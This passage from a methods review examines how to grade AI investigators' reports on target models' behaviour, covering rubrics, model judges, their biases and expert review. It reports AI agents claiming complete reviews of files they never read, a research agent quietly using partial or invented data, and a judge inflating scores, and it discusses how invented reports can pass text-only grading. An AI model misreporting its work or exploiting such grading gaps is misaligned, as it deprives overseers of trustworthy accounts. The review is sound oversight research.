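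The drop of about 20 points overstates how much worse the judges do with three verdicts, because adding a third verdict lowers macro F1 even for random guessing. If all verdicts are equally common, guessing scores about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three, so the judges beat it by roughly 0.2 in both cases. Yes/no scoring still does better, covering about 43–52% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with 29–35% for three verdicts. These figures are rough because real verdicts aren't equally common. The yes/no verdicts also came from merging "partly met" into "not met", which removes every disagreement between those two.

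Yes/no scoring is probably still the better default for a characterization report, with the criteria split finely enough that "partly" rarely comes up. However, if graders count "partly met" as "not met" on a criterion that penalizes a fault, a report that partly commits the fault loses no points.

The wording of the criteria mattered about as much as the choice of verdicts. Agreement with humans rose by 1 to 4 points when Sharma and colleagues added short examples to the criteria. When they had a language model expand and reword the criteria, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points, probably because the rewording changed the meaning or emphasis. A criterion for claim 2 might therefore say "states what the investigator compared the praise with (e.g., the same essay presented as a stranger's)", and a person should write the example.

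### Whether finer criteria help

There is surprisingly little evidence that a judge grades better with a detailed checklist than from a general impression.

Han and colleagues tested it by giving five model judges more and more instructions. The judges graded 45 reports, each also rated by two experts in its subject. The table gives the average correlation between judges and experts, where 1 is a perfect match. It also gives the agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that works for more than two graders.

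| Judge's instructions | Correlation with experts | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|
| Rate overall quality | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Add broad dimensions | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Add 101 fine criteria | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Add expert guidance on each task | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The fine criteria lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.64. This drop is much smaller than the standard deviation across the five judges, about 0.12, so it doesn't show that fine criteria do harm. But using 101 criteria should have raised the correlation somewhat, and it didn't. The judges also agreed with each other less when using the fine criteria than when rating overall quality.

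Expert guidance made the biggest difference, bringing the judges most of the way to the 0.81 correlation between the two experts. But an auditor can't copy it, because it depends on known answers. The tasks in *DEER* come from exam questions, and for each one, an expert who had read the question, the answer and the reasoning behind it listed what an adequate report should contain. That list is close to an answer key. *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, by Yu, Seedat and colleagues, relies on a known answer even more directly. Its method grades accuracy and coverage separately, which would suit characterization reports well, but it extracts its criteria from the requirements of a model answer.

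An expert can't list the behaviors that a report on an unknown target model should mention, but they can give guidance on method, such as which comparison a claim about flattery needs. This might help a judge notice a missing control. However, the improvement in *DEER* came from guidance about content, so it is weak evidence of how much guidance on method would help.

RAND, a US research organization, compared five ways of building an automatic grader. In Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, the simplest puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for one score. Two others split the work. The list-of-items method asks about each required item in a separate call and adds up the yes/no answers, while criteria decomposition has a model break the rubric into weighted subcriteria. In the remaining two, a model rewrites the rubric or software tunes the prompt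 automatically. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better. These are some of the results for the single prompt and for whichever splitting method they tried on that task:

| Task | Grading model | Single prompt | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| Student essays | GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% |
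| Replies to harmful requests | GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| Biology answers | GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Biology answers | GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Biology answers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| Logs of agents ordering DNA | GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 8.6% |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default. Their headline figure, an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower, is relative to weaker baseline graders, not the other four methods. Its advantage over those four ranges from large to nonexistent. Having a model rewrite the rubric raised the error on harmful requests above 43% for every grader, but for most graders it made almost no difference on essays.

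Splitting helped only on the biology answers, and only with the smaller models. The experts who marked those answers had used itemized lists, with up to 22 items per question, whereas the people who marked the essays had given one overall mark. A split grader may do better when the experts' marks are split too, but this is a guess from four tasks, and the biology set has only 48 answers. All five model graders were fairly old and lacked extended reasoning. Current models may handle long lists of criteria better, or need the splitting even less.

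The DNA logs are the closest of these tasks to an audit, since the grader reads a long record of what an AI agent did. Splitting the grade into separate criteria was less accurate on them with all five models. So the case for separate criteria in a characterization report has to be that they show which claim lost points and why, which a single overall score doesn't, rather than that they make grading more accurate.

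### How strict the grader is

*PRBench* reports the most encouraging result on model judges. Two experts and several model judges decided whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion. Average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.603 for o4-mini, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse, at 0.535. By this measure, a good model judge can replace the second expert without reducing agreement.

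The experts' own kappa is not very high, though. Akyürek and colleagues asked for objective criteria that most readers would score the same way, and independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. The two figures are on different scales, but they suggest that professionals agree more easily on what an answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it. They would probably disagree more about a criterion like "the claim that the model avoids criticizing its developer is supported by a fair comparison."

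Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient and lets through claims without evidence, or too strict and fails reports that a careful person would pass. In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, the experts were generally lenient, and counted a criterion as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They passed 73.8% of criteria for plans from the original model and 79.8% for plans from a version trained on rubric scores.

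The model judges followed a stricter rule, under which a criterion failed if the judge found that the relevant part of the plan violated any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or adding needless cost. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 passed only 24.1% of criteria for reference plans that another model had summarized from the published papers. The gap between 24% and 74% suggests that the models were stricter than the experts, but it doesn't measure by how much, because the summaries were often vague and the experts graded different plans. Even when three leading models graded with the same guidelines as the experts, their majority vote had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus.

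How strict a model judge is depends on the model and the prompt, however. Goel and colleagues found that smaller models, which a lab can run on its own machines, were often too lenient when they graded directly against a rubric. Telling them to list the plan's weaknesses before grading made them stricter and brought their verdicts closer to Claude's. A judge that is equally strict with every report can still rank them correctly, but it might fail all of them at a 70% pass mark that made sense for human graders. Anyone who sets a pass mark should therefore check it again after changing the model or the prompt.

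### Evidence that a grader has to open

A more basic problem is that a grader can check most of these criteria just by reading the report. This is true of all six criteria in the five-claim rubric. If the investigator deletes claim 5 and changes claim 1 to say that beginners get answers "about 40% shorter", the report scores 16 / 16. It gets that score whether the investigator measured the 40% on hundreds of prompt pairs or made it up. The quoted transcripts earn their 4 points even if they come from the only conversations that fit the claim.

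Better writing instructions don't fix this, because an honest report and an invented one can contain the same words. Agents in the overclaiming study often left required files unread and then reported a complete review. They would have received full marks on a criterion such as "the report states which files the investigator examined".

*DEER* shows that a report can score well on criteria judged by reading it and poorly on criteria that require checking its sources. A model judge scored five of the seven dimensions by reading the report, and a separate system scored the other two by opening the cited sources. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 in reasoning mode scored 7.92 out of 10 for format and style, 5.70 for sound analysis and 2.27 for the integrity of its information. With search, integrity rose to 6.92, but format fell to 7.18 and analysis to 5.14. A grader who only read the reports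 would have preferred the version written without search, though its evidence was far weaker. The low integrity score doesn't mean that most of the claims were false, since a model that can't search has trouble citing sources that anyone can check, but readers still need to know about the weaker evidence.

Counting what a report covers has a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues found moderate correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of their three systems, partly because longer reports meet more criteria. They also report that Gemini's research agent gave 111 citations, 81% of them accurate, while Perplexity's gave 31, 90% of them accurate. That works out to about 90 accurate and 21 inaccurate citations for Gemini, and 28 accurate and 3 inaccurate for Perplexity. Gemini had the higher rubric score, 67.7% against 56.6%. It may deserve that score because it gave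 more accurate citations, but the total doesn't show the trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

A rubric for characterization reports therefore needs some criteria that send the grader to the investigator's files or back to the target model. For claim 1, they might be:

- Every quoted reply appears in the saved transcripts, and the investigator's own prompts didn't ask for a short answer.
- The 40% figure follows from all the prompt pairs in the log, not just the quoted ones.
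- A rerun of 20 randomly chosen pairs again gives shorter answers to beginners on average.

The first criterion catches invented or misleading quotations, and much of that check needs only a text search. The second catches selective reporting, as long as the log is complete and the investigator couldn't edit it. The third catches results due to chance. All three test the claim only on the investigator's own prompts, so passing them doesn't show that beginners get shorter answers on other prompts.

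The tools for the first step largely exist. *DEER* splits a report into claims, links each one to its sources, even when the citation appears several sentences earlier, and checks whether the sources support it. In tests against human annotations, the chosen setup recovered about 91% of the claims and reached an F1 of 0.87 when checking them. Grading a full report, rubric included, cost about $0.50 to $1.00. The same approach could link claims to transcripts, but the check for support would have to change. A single web page can be enough to support a claim about a company's revenue, but a claim about what a model usually does has to be checked against the counts, because one transcript can only show that the model did something once.

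It is safer to treat the three evidence criteria as a condition than to add them to the total, so that a claim that fails them earns no points for being specific, quantified or clearly written. If each were instead worth 5 points, on top of the original 16, an investigator who invented the quotations and the 40% figure would fail all three but still score 16 / 31, or 52%, for a specific, well-organized report with numbers in it. Larger weights would lower that score without solving the problem. Sharma and colleagues give their mandatory criteria the largest weights and still warn that a total of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps in the core requirements or merely a lack of polish.

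## Model judges that score or compare whole reports

A model judge can give one verdict on a whole report instead of going through a list of criteria. In pointwise judging, it reads one report and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two reports and picks the better one. Both are easy to set up because nobody has to write a rubric, but anyone reading the verdict has to guess what the judge rewarded.

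### A score or a choice

A pointwise score lets a team set a pass mark and compare reports written months apart, as long as a 7 always means the same thing. In practice, judges use only a small part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had model judges score each response ten times. The scores bunched near the top and often tied, and at least one rating in five differed from the score the judge gave that response most often. If nearly every report gets an 8 or a 9, a one-point change between runs can move a report from the bottom of the list to the top.

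A judge's score can also fail to reflect problems it flagged. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model auditor reviewed research projects with planted flaws. It flagged one kind of flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the matching score as far as its rubric required. In 17 of 23 projects, it also rounded its overall average up just enough to reach "Accept". The paper recommends having models list the problems and ordinary software compute the grade, which seems sensible for characterization reports too.

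Pairwise judging avoids the crowded scale and can separate two reports that would both get an 8. However, it only ranks them. If one investigator invented half of its claims and another invented two thirds, the first may well win, and the verdict gives no warning about either. The usual way to turn many such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the quality scores of reports A and B. If A scores 1 point higher than B, it should win about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. A Bradley-Terry score therefore can't be compared with a pass mark unless some of the reports being compared are of known quality.

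A judge's choice between two reports can also depend on which one it reads first. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The designs ran to about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. Model judges then chose which design in each pair was sounder, once in each order. Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs; random guessing would do so in 25%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, which implies that its choice changed with the order in about 46% of pairs.

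When Opus 4.6 got only one order right, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so the flips weren't simply guesses. The obvious remedy is to run both orders and discard verdicts that change. For Opus 4.6, this would leave about 54% of the pairs, with roughly four fifths of the verdicts correct. The test pairs are harder than average because Ebadian and colleagues removed those that some models found easy, and they estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid. The result is still relevant because telling a sound experiment from a subtly flawed one is a large part of grading an investigator.

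### Ten pairs of AI-written reports

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest test of a judge on this kind of work. The team had built a system that proposes research ideas, and an AI pipeline ran experiments on the ideas and wrote up the results. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs. To check its verdicts, the team recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs, with five people per pair, using the judge's criteria and without knowing which system had proposed the ideas.

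The judge agreed with 68% of the individual verdicts (95% confidence interval 54–80%), while two participants who compared the same pair agreed 58% of the time. The judge matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge matches the expert consensus more closely than a typical individual does.

Ten pairs are too few to support much of this. Someone flipping a coin would match the majority on at least eight of them about 5% of the time. Matching 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Having 50 participants helps less than it might seem, because they all judged the same ten pairs. The interval around the judge's 68% also includes the participants' 58%.

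The judge agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other, but a judge can do that just by always picking the report most experts would prefer. Suppose each expert independently has a 70% chance of choosing that report. Two experts then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while such a judge agrees with each expert 70% of the time. These numbers are almost exactly the ones in the study.

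Suppose that in every pair, the report most experts prefer is better written, but its main finding is false. If 70% of the experts' verdicts favor these reports, a judge that always picks them agrees with 70% of the verdicts and is wrong every time. To measure accuracy, researchers need pairs where they know which report is right. They could get some from models with planted behaviors, by pairing a report that identifies the behavior with an equally well-written one that doesn't.

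### Asking people to approve the judge's verdict

Some validation studies report much higher figures because they ask people an easier question. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to score AI-written research reports, then checked ten of its evaluations, covering 254 criteria. Five annotators with research experience read each report and a reference report, and marked the judge's score and reasoning on each criterion as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Of their 1,270 marks, 1,238 (97.5%) were "reasonable".

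Asking annotators whether a judge's score is reasonable measures acceptance more than agreement. An annotator who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may accept an 8 that comes with a decent argument, and might have accepted a 5 just as readily. Seeing the judge's score can also pull the annotator's own opinion toward it. In the study of paired reports, participants had to choose for themselves, and agreement was 68%. Part of the gap arises because a single criterion is easier to judge than a whole report, but how the question was asked probably accounts for much of it.

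Shi and colleagues also report very high agreement among the annotators, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. Like kappa, this statistic corrects for chance agreement, but its correction is small when one answer dominates. The annotators agreed that the judge was usually reasonable, but their marks suggest that they hardly agreed on when it wasn't. They made 32 "unreasonable" marks, spread over 29 criteria, so at least 26 of those criteria had a single dissenter. A kappa for several raters, computed from the same counts, is between 0.02 and 0.07. Kappa is known to be low when nearly all answers are the same, but the marks were also spread much as they would be by chance. If each annotator had rejected 2.5% of the judgments at random, the marks would have fallen on about 30 criteria.

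The researchers could make this design more informative by adding a control. They could raise or lower some of the judge's scores by three points, have a model write reasons for the new scores, and mix them in with the real ones. If annotators accepted 90% of the altered scores, their 97.5% acceptance of the real ones would be weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

### Judging interpretations and hypotheses

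Many claims about a model's behavior are interpretations of its replies, such as the claim that it avoids criticizing its developer. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem using interviews with mathematics teachers. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what each speaker meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, scored all the interpretations, and trained people rated a sample of 60.

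The judge and the people ranked the five models in a loosely similar order (a rank correlation of 0.60), but with only five models this could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Both put the same two models at the bottom. One of those two often stopped mid-sentence, a flaw that takes little interpretive skill to notice. The researchers suggest using such a judge to screen out poor models and having people evaluate the rest.

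The individual disagreements are more useful for an auditor. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot," and a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2, with the explanation that it introduced information the speaker hadn't stated. In another case, the judge gave 5 to an interpretation that stayed close to the topic of the interview, but people gave it 2.22 because it had little support. A judge that scores this way would mark down a sound inference about flattery and reward a claim that repeats the transcript's vocabulary.

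Researchers can also do without a verdict and measure how probable a language model finds a claim. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tried this on 1,323 published papers. For each paper, a model had to pick out the real hypothesis from 16 candidates, given the background and the research question. In the simpler of their two methods, the score of a hypothesis with n tokens is

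score = −(1/n) × sum of log P(token | background, question, earlier tokens)

and the lowest score wins. Seven small and medium-sized open models put the real hypothesis first 33.0% of the time on average across both methods. GPT-5, asked to rank the candidates in words, managed 16.6%. Random choice would give about 6%.

Rajwal and colleagues also report that GPT-5 did worse than chance in head-to-head comparisons, ranking the real hypothesis above a rival only 37.4% of the time. The figure is below chance because of their scoring rule. GPT-5 named only its top five hypotheses, and when it left out the real one, they counted a loss to all 15 rivals, including the ten it had also left out. Counting those ten as ties raises the figure to about 57%. The small models still did better, at 69–74% with the simpler method.

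This doesn't make probability a good score for characterization reports. The researchers acknowledge that the real hypotheses, which experts wrote, may simply read more fluently than the alternatives. More seriously, a model assigns higher probability to predictable claims. "The target flatters its users" would score well for almost any target. A true report that a target gives worse code to people who mention a particular employer would score badly, although audits are meant to find such behavior.

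### Noise from one run to the next

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same input. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers. An identical rerun moved the overall score by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. These changes largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of prompts, but a team deciding whether to act on a single report has no such average. An investigator that can resubmit its report may also eventually get a lucky score.

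*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that turning off the randomness in the judge's output lowered agreement with human ratings. Repeating the judgment and taking the majority works better, at least against random errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent from run to run, a majority of five runs is right 94% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the judge misreads the same 20% of reports on every run.

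Rerunning one judge also doesn't show how much a grade depends on the choice of judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges were consistent with themselves 86% of the time but agreed with each other only 76%. A grade should therefore come with its spread across several judges as well as across reruns.

### Fluent, detailed and long reports

Good presentation can mislead a judge. In *Tampered ML*, judges sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific or followed common practice. In one case, the judge noticed that a design leaked information it shouldn't have used, but credited the design for openly disclosing the leak. A judge could likewise favor an investigator's report because it describes a bad control precisely.

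Model judges have similar problems in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes judges that score surface features as if they were quality and sometimes report flaws that the answers don't have. Fluent medical language can hide shallow reasoning, both in the answers and in the judge's own explanations.

Evidence on length is less direct. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that early work on model judges found a bias toward longer answers, but this may have changed with newer models. The flawed and original designs in *Tampered ML* were nearly the same length, so comparing them can't show whether judges favor longer reports. A grading team can test its own judge for this bias by padding a report with restatements and background, but no new findings, and checking whether the judge rates the padded version above the original.

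### Reports from the judge's own family

A judge may also favor text from its own model family. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model can deserve the high scores it gives itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing the judge's scores with trusted judgments of the same responses. Suppose a judge gives its own reports an average of 8 and other models' reports 6.5, while a trusted panel gives them 7.4 and 6.5. The judge's gap is 1.5 points and the panel's is 0.9, so self-preference accounts for 0.6 points.

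Newer measurements that account for answer quality still show a bias toward the judge's own model family, though not for every judge. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but the small Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the judges Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient toward responses from their own families.

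Hiding the author's name barely reduces a model judge's bias toward its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favorably than outside judges ranked the same answers. Removing the model names eliminated only about 8% of this bias, so most of it seems to come from the text itself.

The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the investigator. The study of paired reports did this, with a Claude model writing and GPT-5.5 judging, so its results don't measure self-preference. In an audit, the judge may also share a family with the target model. A Claude judge might treat a report of dishonesty differently when the target is Claude than when it is Gemini. The studies above measured preferences based on who wrote a text, and their results may not carry over to preferences based on which model the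 text criticizes.

### Blind spots the judge shares with the investigator

A judge can be impartial and still make the same mistake as the investigator. Suppose an investigator mistakes a target's evasive answers about its developer for balanced ones, and reports that the target criticizes its developer freely. If the judge also mistakes them for balanced answers, it will approve the claim, and its score will look like independent confirmation.

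*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often with models from the same developer and with more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A stronger judge should make fewer errors, but the errors it does make are more likely to match a strong investigator's.

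It's less clear that a judge from another company solves this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges chose between responses, and those from different providers had errors about as correlated as those from the same provider. This task is closer to grading reports than the multiple-choice questions in the main analysis of *Correlated Errors*. Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge.

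A panel of judges therefore contains less evidence than its size suggests. If n judges have equally reliable scores and an average error correlation of ρ, their mean is about as precise as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.4, that is 10 / 4.6, or about two. If eight of the ten approve a claim, the result looks like a clear majority but may reflect a single shared misreading. Using judges from several families is still worthwhile against self-preference, but it doesn't replace checking the evidence.

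### Letting the judge see the evidence

A judge that sees only the final report has to rely on what the investigator chose to include. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that such a judge falls back on its prior beliefs when the decisive evidence isn't in the text, and may penalize valid work it doesn't recognize. In a small test in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a text-only judge often couldn't distinguish research ideas that scientists had carried out from untested ideas written by a model.

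Feedback from a judge that hasn't seen the evidence can make answers worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model revised its answers using reports from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to follow. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no report, the share reached 87%. On arithmetic, the judge's reports made no clear difference.

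Checking the files behind a report is most useful when the investigator has left something out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested systems that carry out research projects and write papers about them. One system, Agent Laboratory, evaluated its method on only part of the supplied data in one run, and on data it had made up in another. Neither run's paper disclosed this, but the code and logs showed it. The study found that such failures were much easier to detect with those files than from the paper alone.

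A judge with access to the evidence may still use it poorly. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested how well judges evaluate research agents' reasoning, tool use and reports. The best overall scores were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for report quality. Several leading models spotted structural errors in tool use fairly easily but had much more trouble noticing when a statement didn't follow from the evidence. Models built for agentic work did best but cost more.

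These studies support letting judges open the files, but they didn't test judges that could also question the target model, for example by trying new questions to check the claim about shorter answers for beginners. This could plausibly improve grading, but the benefit hasn't been measured. A judge that questions the model is also investigating it, so the judge's prompts and transcripts need to be saved for someone to check too.

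## Review by human experts

A human expert can open the investigator's files and question the target model, and probably shares fewer blind spots with the investigator than another language model does. Researchers therefore tend to judge cheaper graders against expert opinion, even though the experts in *PRBench* agreed only moderately with each other. A careful review takes days, and researchers disagree about how much to trust the result.

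### What a reviewer does with five claims

A reviewer of the five-claim report would first note, for each claim, what result would disprove it. No result could disprove claim 5 ("generally well aligned"), so the reviewer can send it back at once.

The next step is for reviewers to read a random sample of transcripts from the full log, because the investigator chose the ones quoted in the report. If one in twenty logged conversations contradicts the report's description, a random sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95³⁰).

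The reviewer then repeats some of the probes on the target model and rewords others. If answers get shorter after "I'm a beginner" but not after "I've just started learning this", the effect may depend on the wording rather than the user's experience.

Expertise matters most in the search for other explanations. The model may shorten its answer after any personal remark, which the reviewer can test by adding "I have a dog". For claim 4, the model may assume that a French question about pensions is about France and an English one is about the United States or Britain. It would then be answering two different questions rather than taking two positions on one. The reviewer can test this by naming the country in both versions.

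Here is a rough guess at the time this takes:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read the report and decide what would refute each claim | 1 |
| Read 30 transcripts for each of claims 1 to 4, at two minutes each | 4 |
| Repeat and reword the probes | 6 |
| Test other explanations | 8 |
| Write the review | 1 |

At $100 an hour, these 20 hours cost $2,000, plus a much smaller amount for running the target model. Claim 3 would probably take the longest because the reviewer has to find other companies with comparable failings. In *DEER*, grading a research report automatically cost at most about a dollar.

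Expert review can also be much quicker and cheaper. In a 2025 study of research ideas, reviewers earned $50 and spent an average of 52.5 minutes on a short paper and its code, which is too little time to do the work in the table.

### Two papers graded by people who knew the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) arranged a much more thorough review in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

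The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. For one paper, an agent had to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is losing accuracy on new data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, saw them fail, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference a "huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example" fallacy. An investigator makes the same mistake if it tries six prompts, sees no flattery, and reports that the target doesn't flatter.

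The other agent tried to break a chatbot's personality into traits that researchers could adjust separately. David Africa objected that the traits looked hand-picked, that one measure might be circular, and that the agent seemed to have made its choices after seeing the results. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the code or logs that the agents had faked anything. The agents had dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them, and they supplied code that reproduced their results. A grader who checked only the numbers might well have passed both papers. The reviewers rejected them because the numbers didn't support the conclusions, a problem that an expert should catch in a characterization report. They also marked the papers down for lack of originality, though a report on a model's behavior can be true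 and useful without being original.

The reviewers assessed only two papers and knew that an AI had written them. They were also co-authors of the study and had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, a view that these failures support. Reviewers with fewer ties to the project might have been kinder, but the flaws these reviewers describe sound serious enough for a rejection anyway.

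The study, in effect a characterization report on Opus 4.8, also shows where experts disagree. The researchers agreed that the agents settled on an approach too early and didn't start over when it failed. They couldn't agree on whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgment or "epistemic lock-in" (getting stuck in a belief). If this is typical, expert reviewers will agree more about a model's behavior than about its causes.

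### The same paper before two committees

The best evidence on how often expert reviewers agree is older and comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a larger repeat in 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%, so kappa is only about 0.34. In both years, one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

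Some of these papers were borderline. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16% if two decisions count as consistent whenever the responsible chair had marked one as open to change toward the other. Conference reviewers are also busy and often not specialists in the paper's exact topic, so a paid expert with 20 hours should do better. But more time and knowledge probably wouldn't remove all disagreement. In a survey of authors at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, though they presumably knew those papers well.

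Reviewers in 2021 could also flag papers for ethical concerns. Of the duplicated papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three were on both lists. Deciding whether a model's behavior is "concerning" is a similar judgment, so a team that relies on one expert may get a very different list than another expert would have given.

A team can make expert scores more reliable by averaging more of them. If the average score from one group of reviewers has a correlation of r with that from another group, then with k times as many reviewers the expected correlation is

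k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

provided that the reviewers' errors are independent. In 2021, the committees' average final scores had a correlation of about 0.59, usually with at least three reviewers each. Tripling the number of reviewers would raise it to about 0.81. If reviewers of characterization reports were no more consistent than this, a score that reliable would take about nine of them, or $18,000 for the five-claim report.

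None of this shows whether the reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence compared scores with later citations and found no correlation among the 414 accepted papers. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores later got more citations. They conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This evidence is limited because citations measure influence rather than truth, and because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. Still, it gives some reason to trust an expert's rejection more than an approval.

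### Ratings before and after the experiments

It is possible to see how well experts predict results by asking them to rate an idea, having someone try it, and asking for ratings again. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with 43 ideas for research on language models, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. They randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

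| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, before the experiments | 6.00 | 4.83 |
| Effectiveness, after | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall, before | 5.38 | 4.60 |
| Overall, after | 3.41 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, experts rated the AI's ideas higher on both measures. Afterward, the human ideas scored higher on both, but 43 projects are too few to show that the human ideas were better. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas lost more points than the human ideas did, and this happened on all four measures that the reviewers used both times.

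Si and colleagues looked for the reason in the reviewers' comments. When reviewers had only the idea, they often assumed that the method would work, writing things like "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once they had the results, they saw that many methods barely helped, and noticed missing comparisons and high costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. The executors had replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the AI projects, but the result was the same without those six.

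The ideas all concerned ways of prompting and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. A characterization report also differs from an idea because it already contains results. But a reviewer who only reads the report is in much the same position as the reviewers who saw only ideas. "Beginners get answers about 40% shorter" sounds plausible, and a reviewer can easily judge the claim as if somebody had measured the 40% properly. Checking it takes far less than 100 hours, because a language model answers in seconds.

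### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that expert review will become less reliable as AI agents do more of the research. They consider a future in which agents do most of the work of finding out whether the next model is safe. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). Their argument doesn't assume that the agents sabotage anything.

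Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what results from a proxy imply about real danger, are hard to supervise. A safety assessment requires many such decisions, which someone must then combine. If people's judgment of these tasks is consistently biased, agents trained on it will learn the bias, and people who review the agents' work are likely to miss the resulting errors.

Scientists have often shared the same mistaken belief. Most 19th-century physicists, for example, thought that light waves travelled through an ether. Later experiments usually correct such mistakes. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the agents have to get these judgments right the first time.

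Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research should be harder to spot:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is taking a test.
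- Agents that share weights and training data make more correlated errors than people do.
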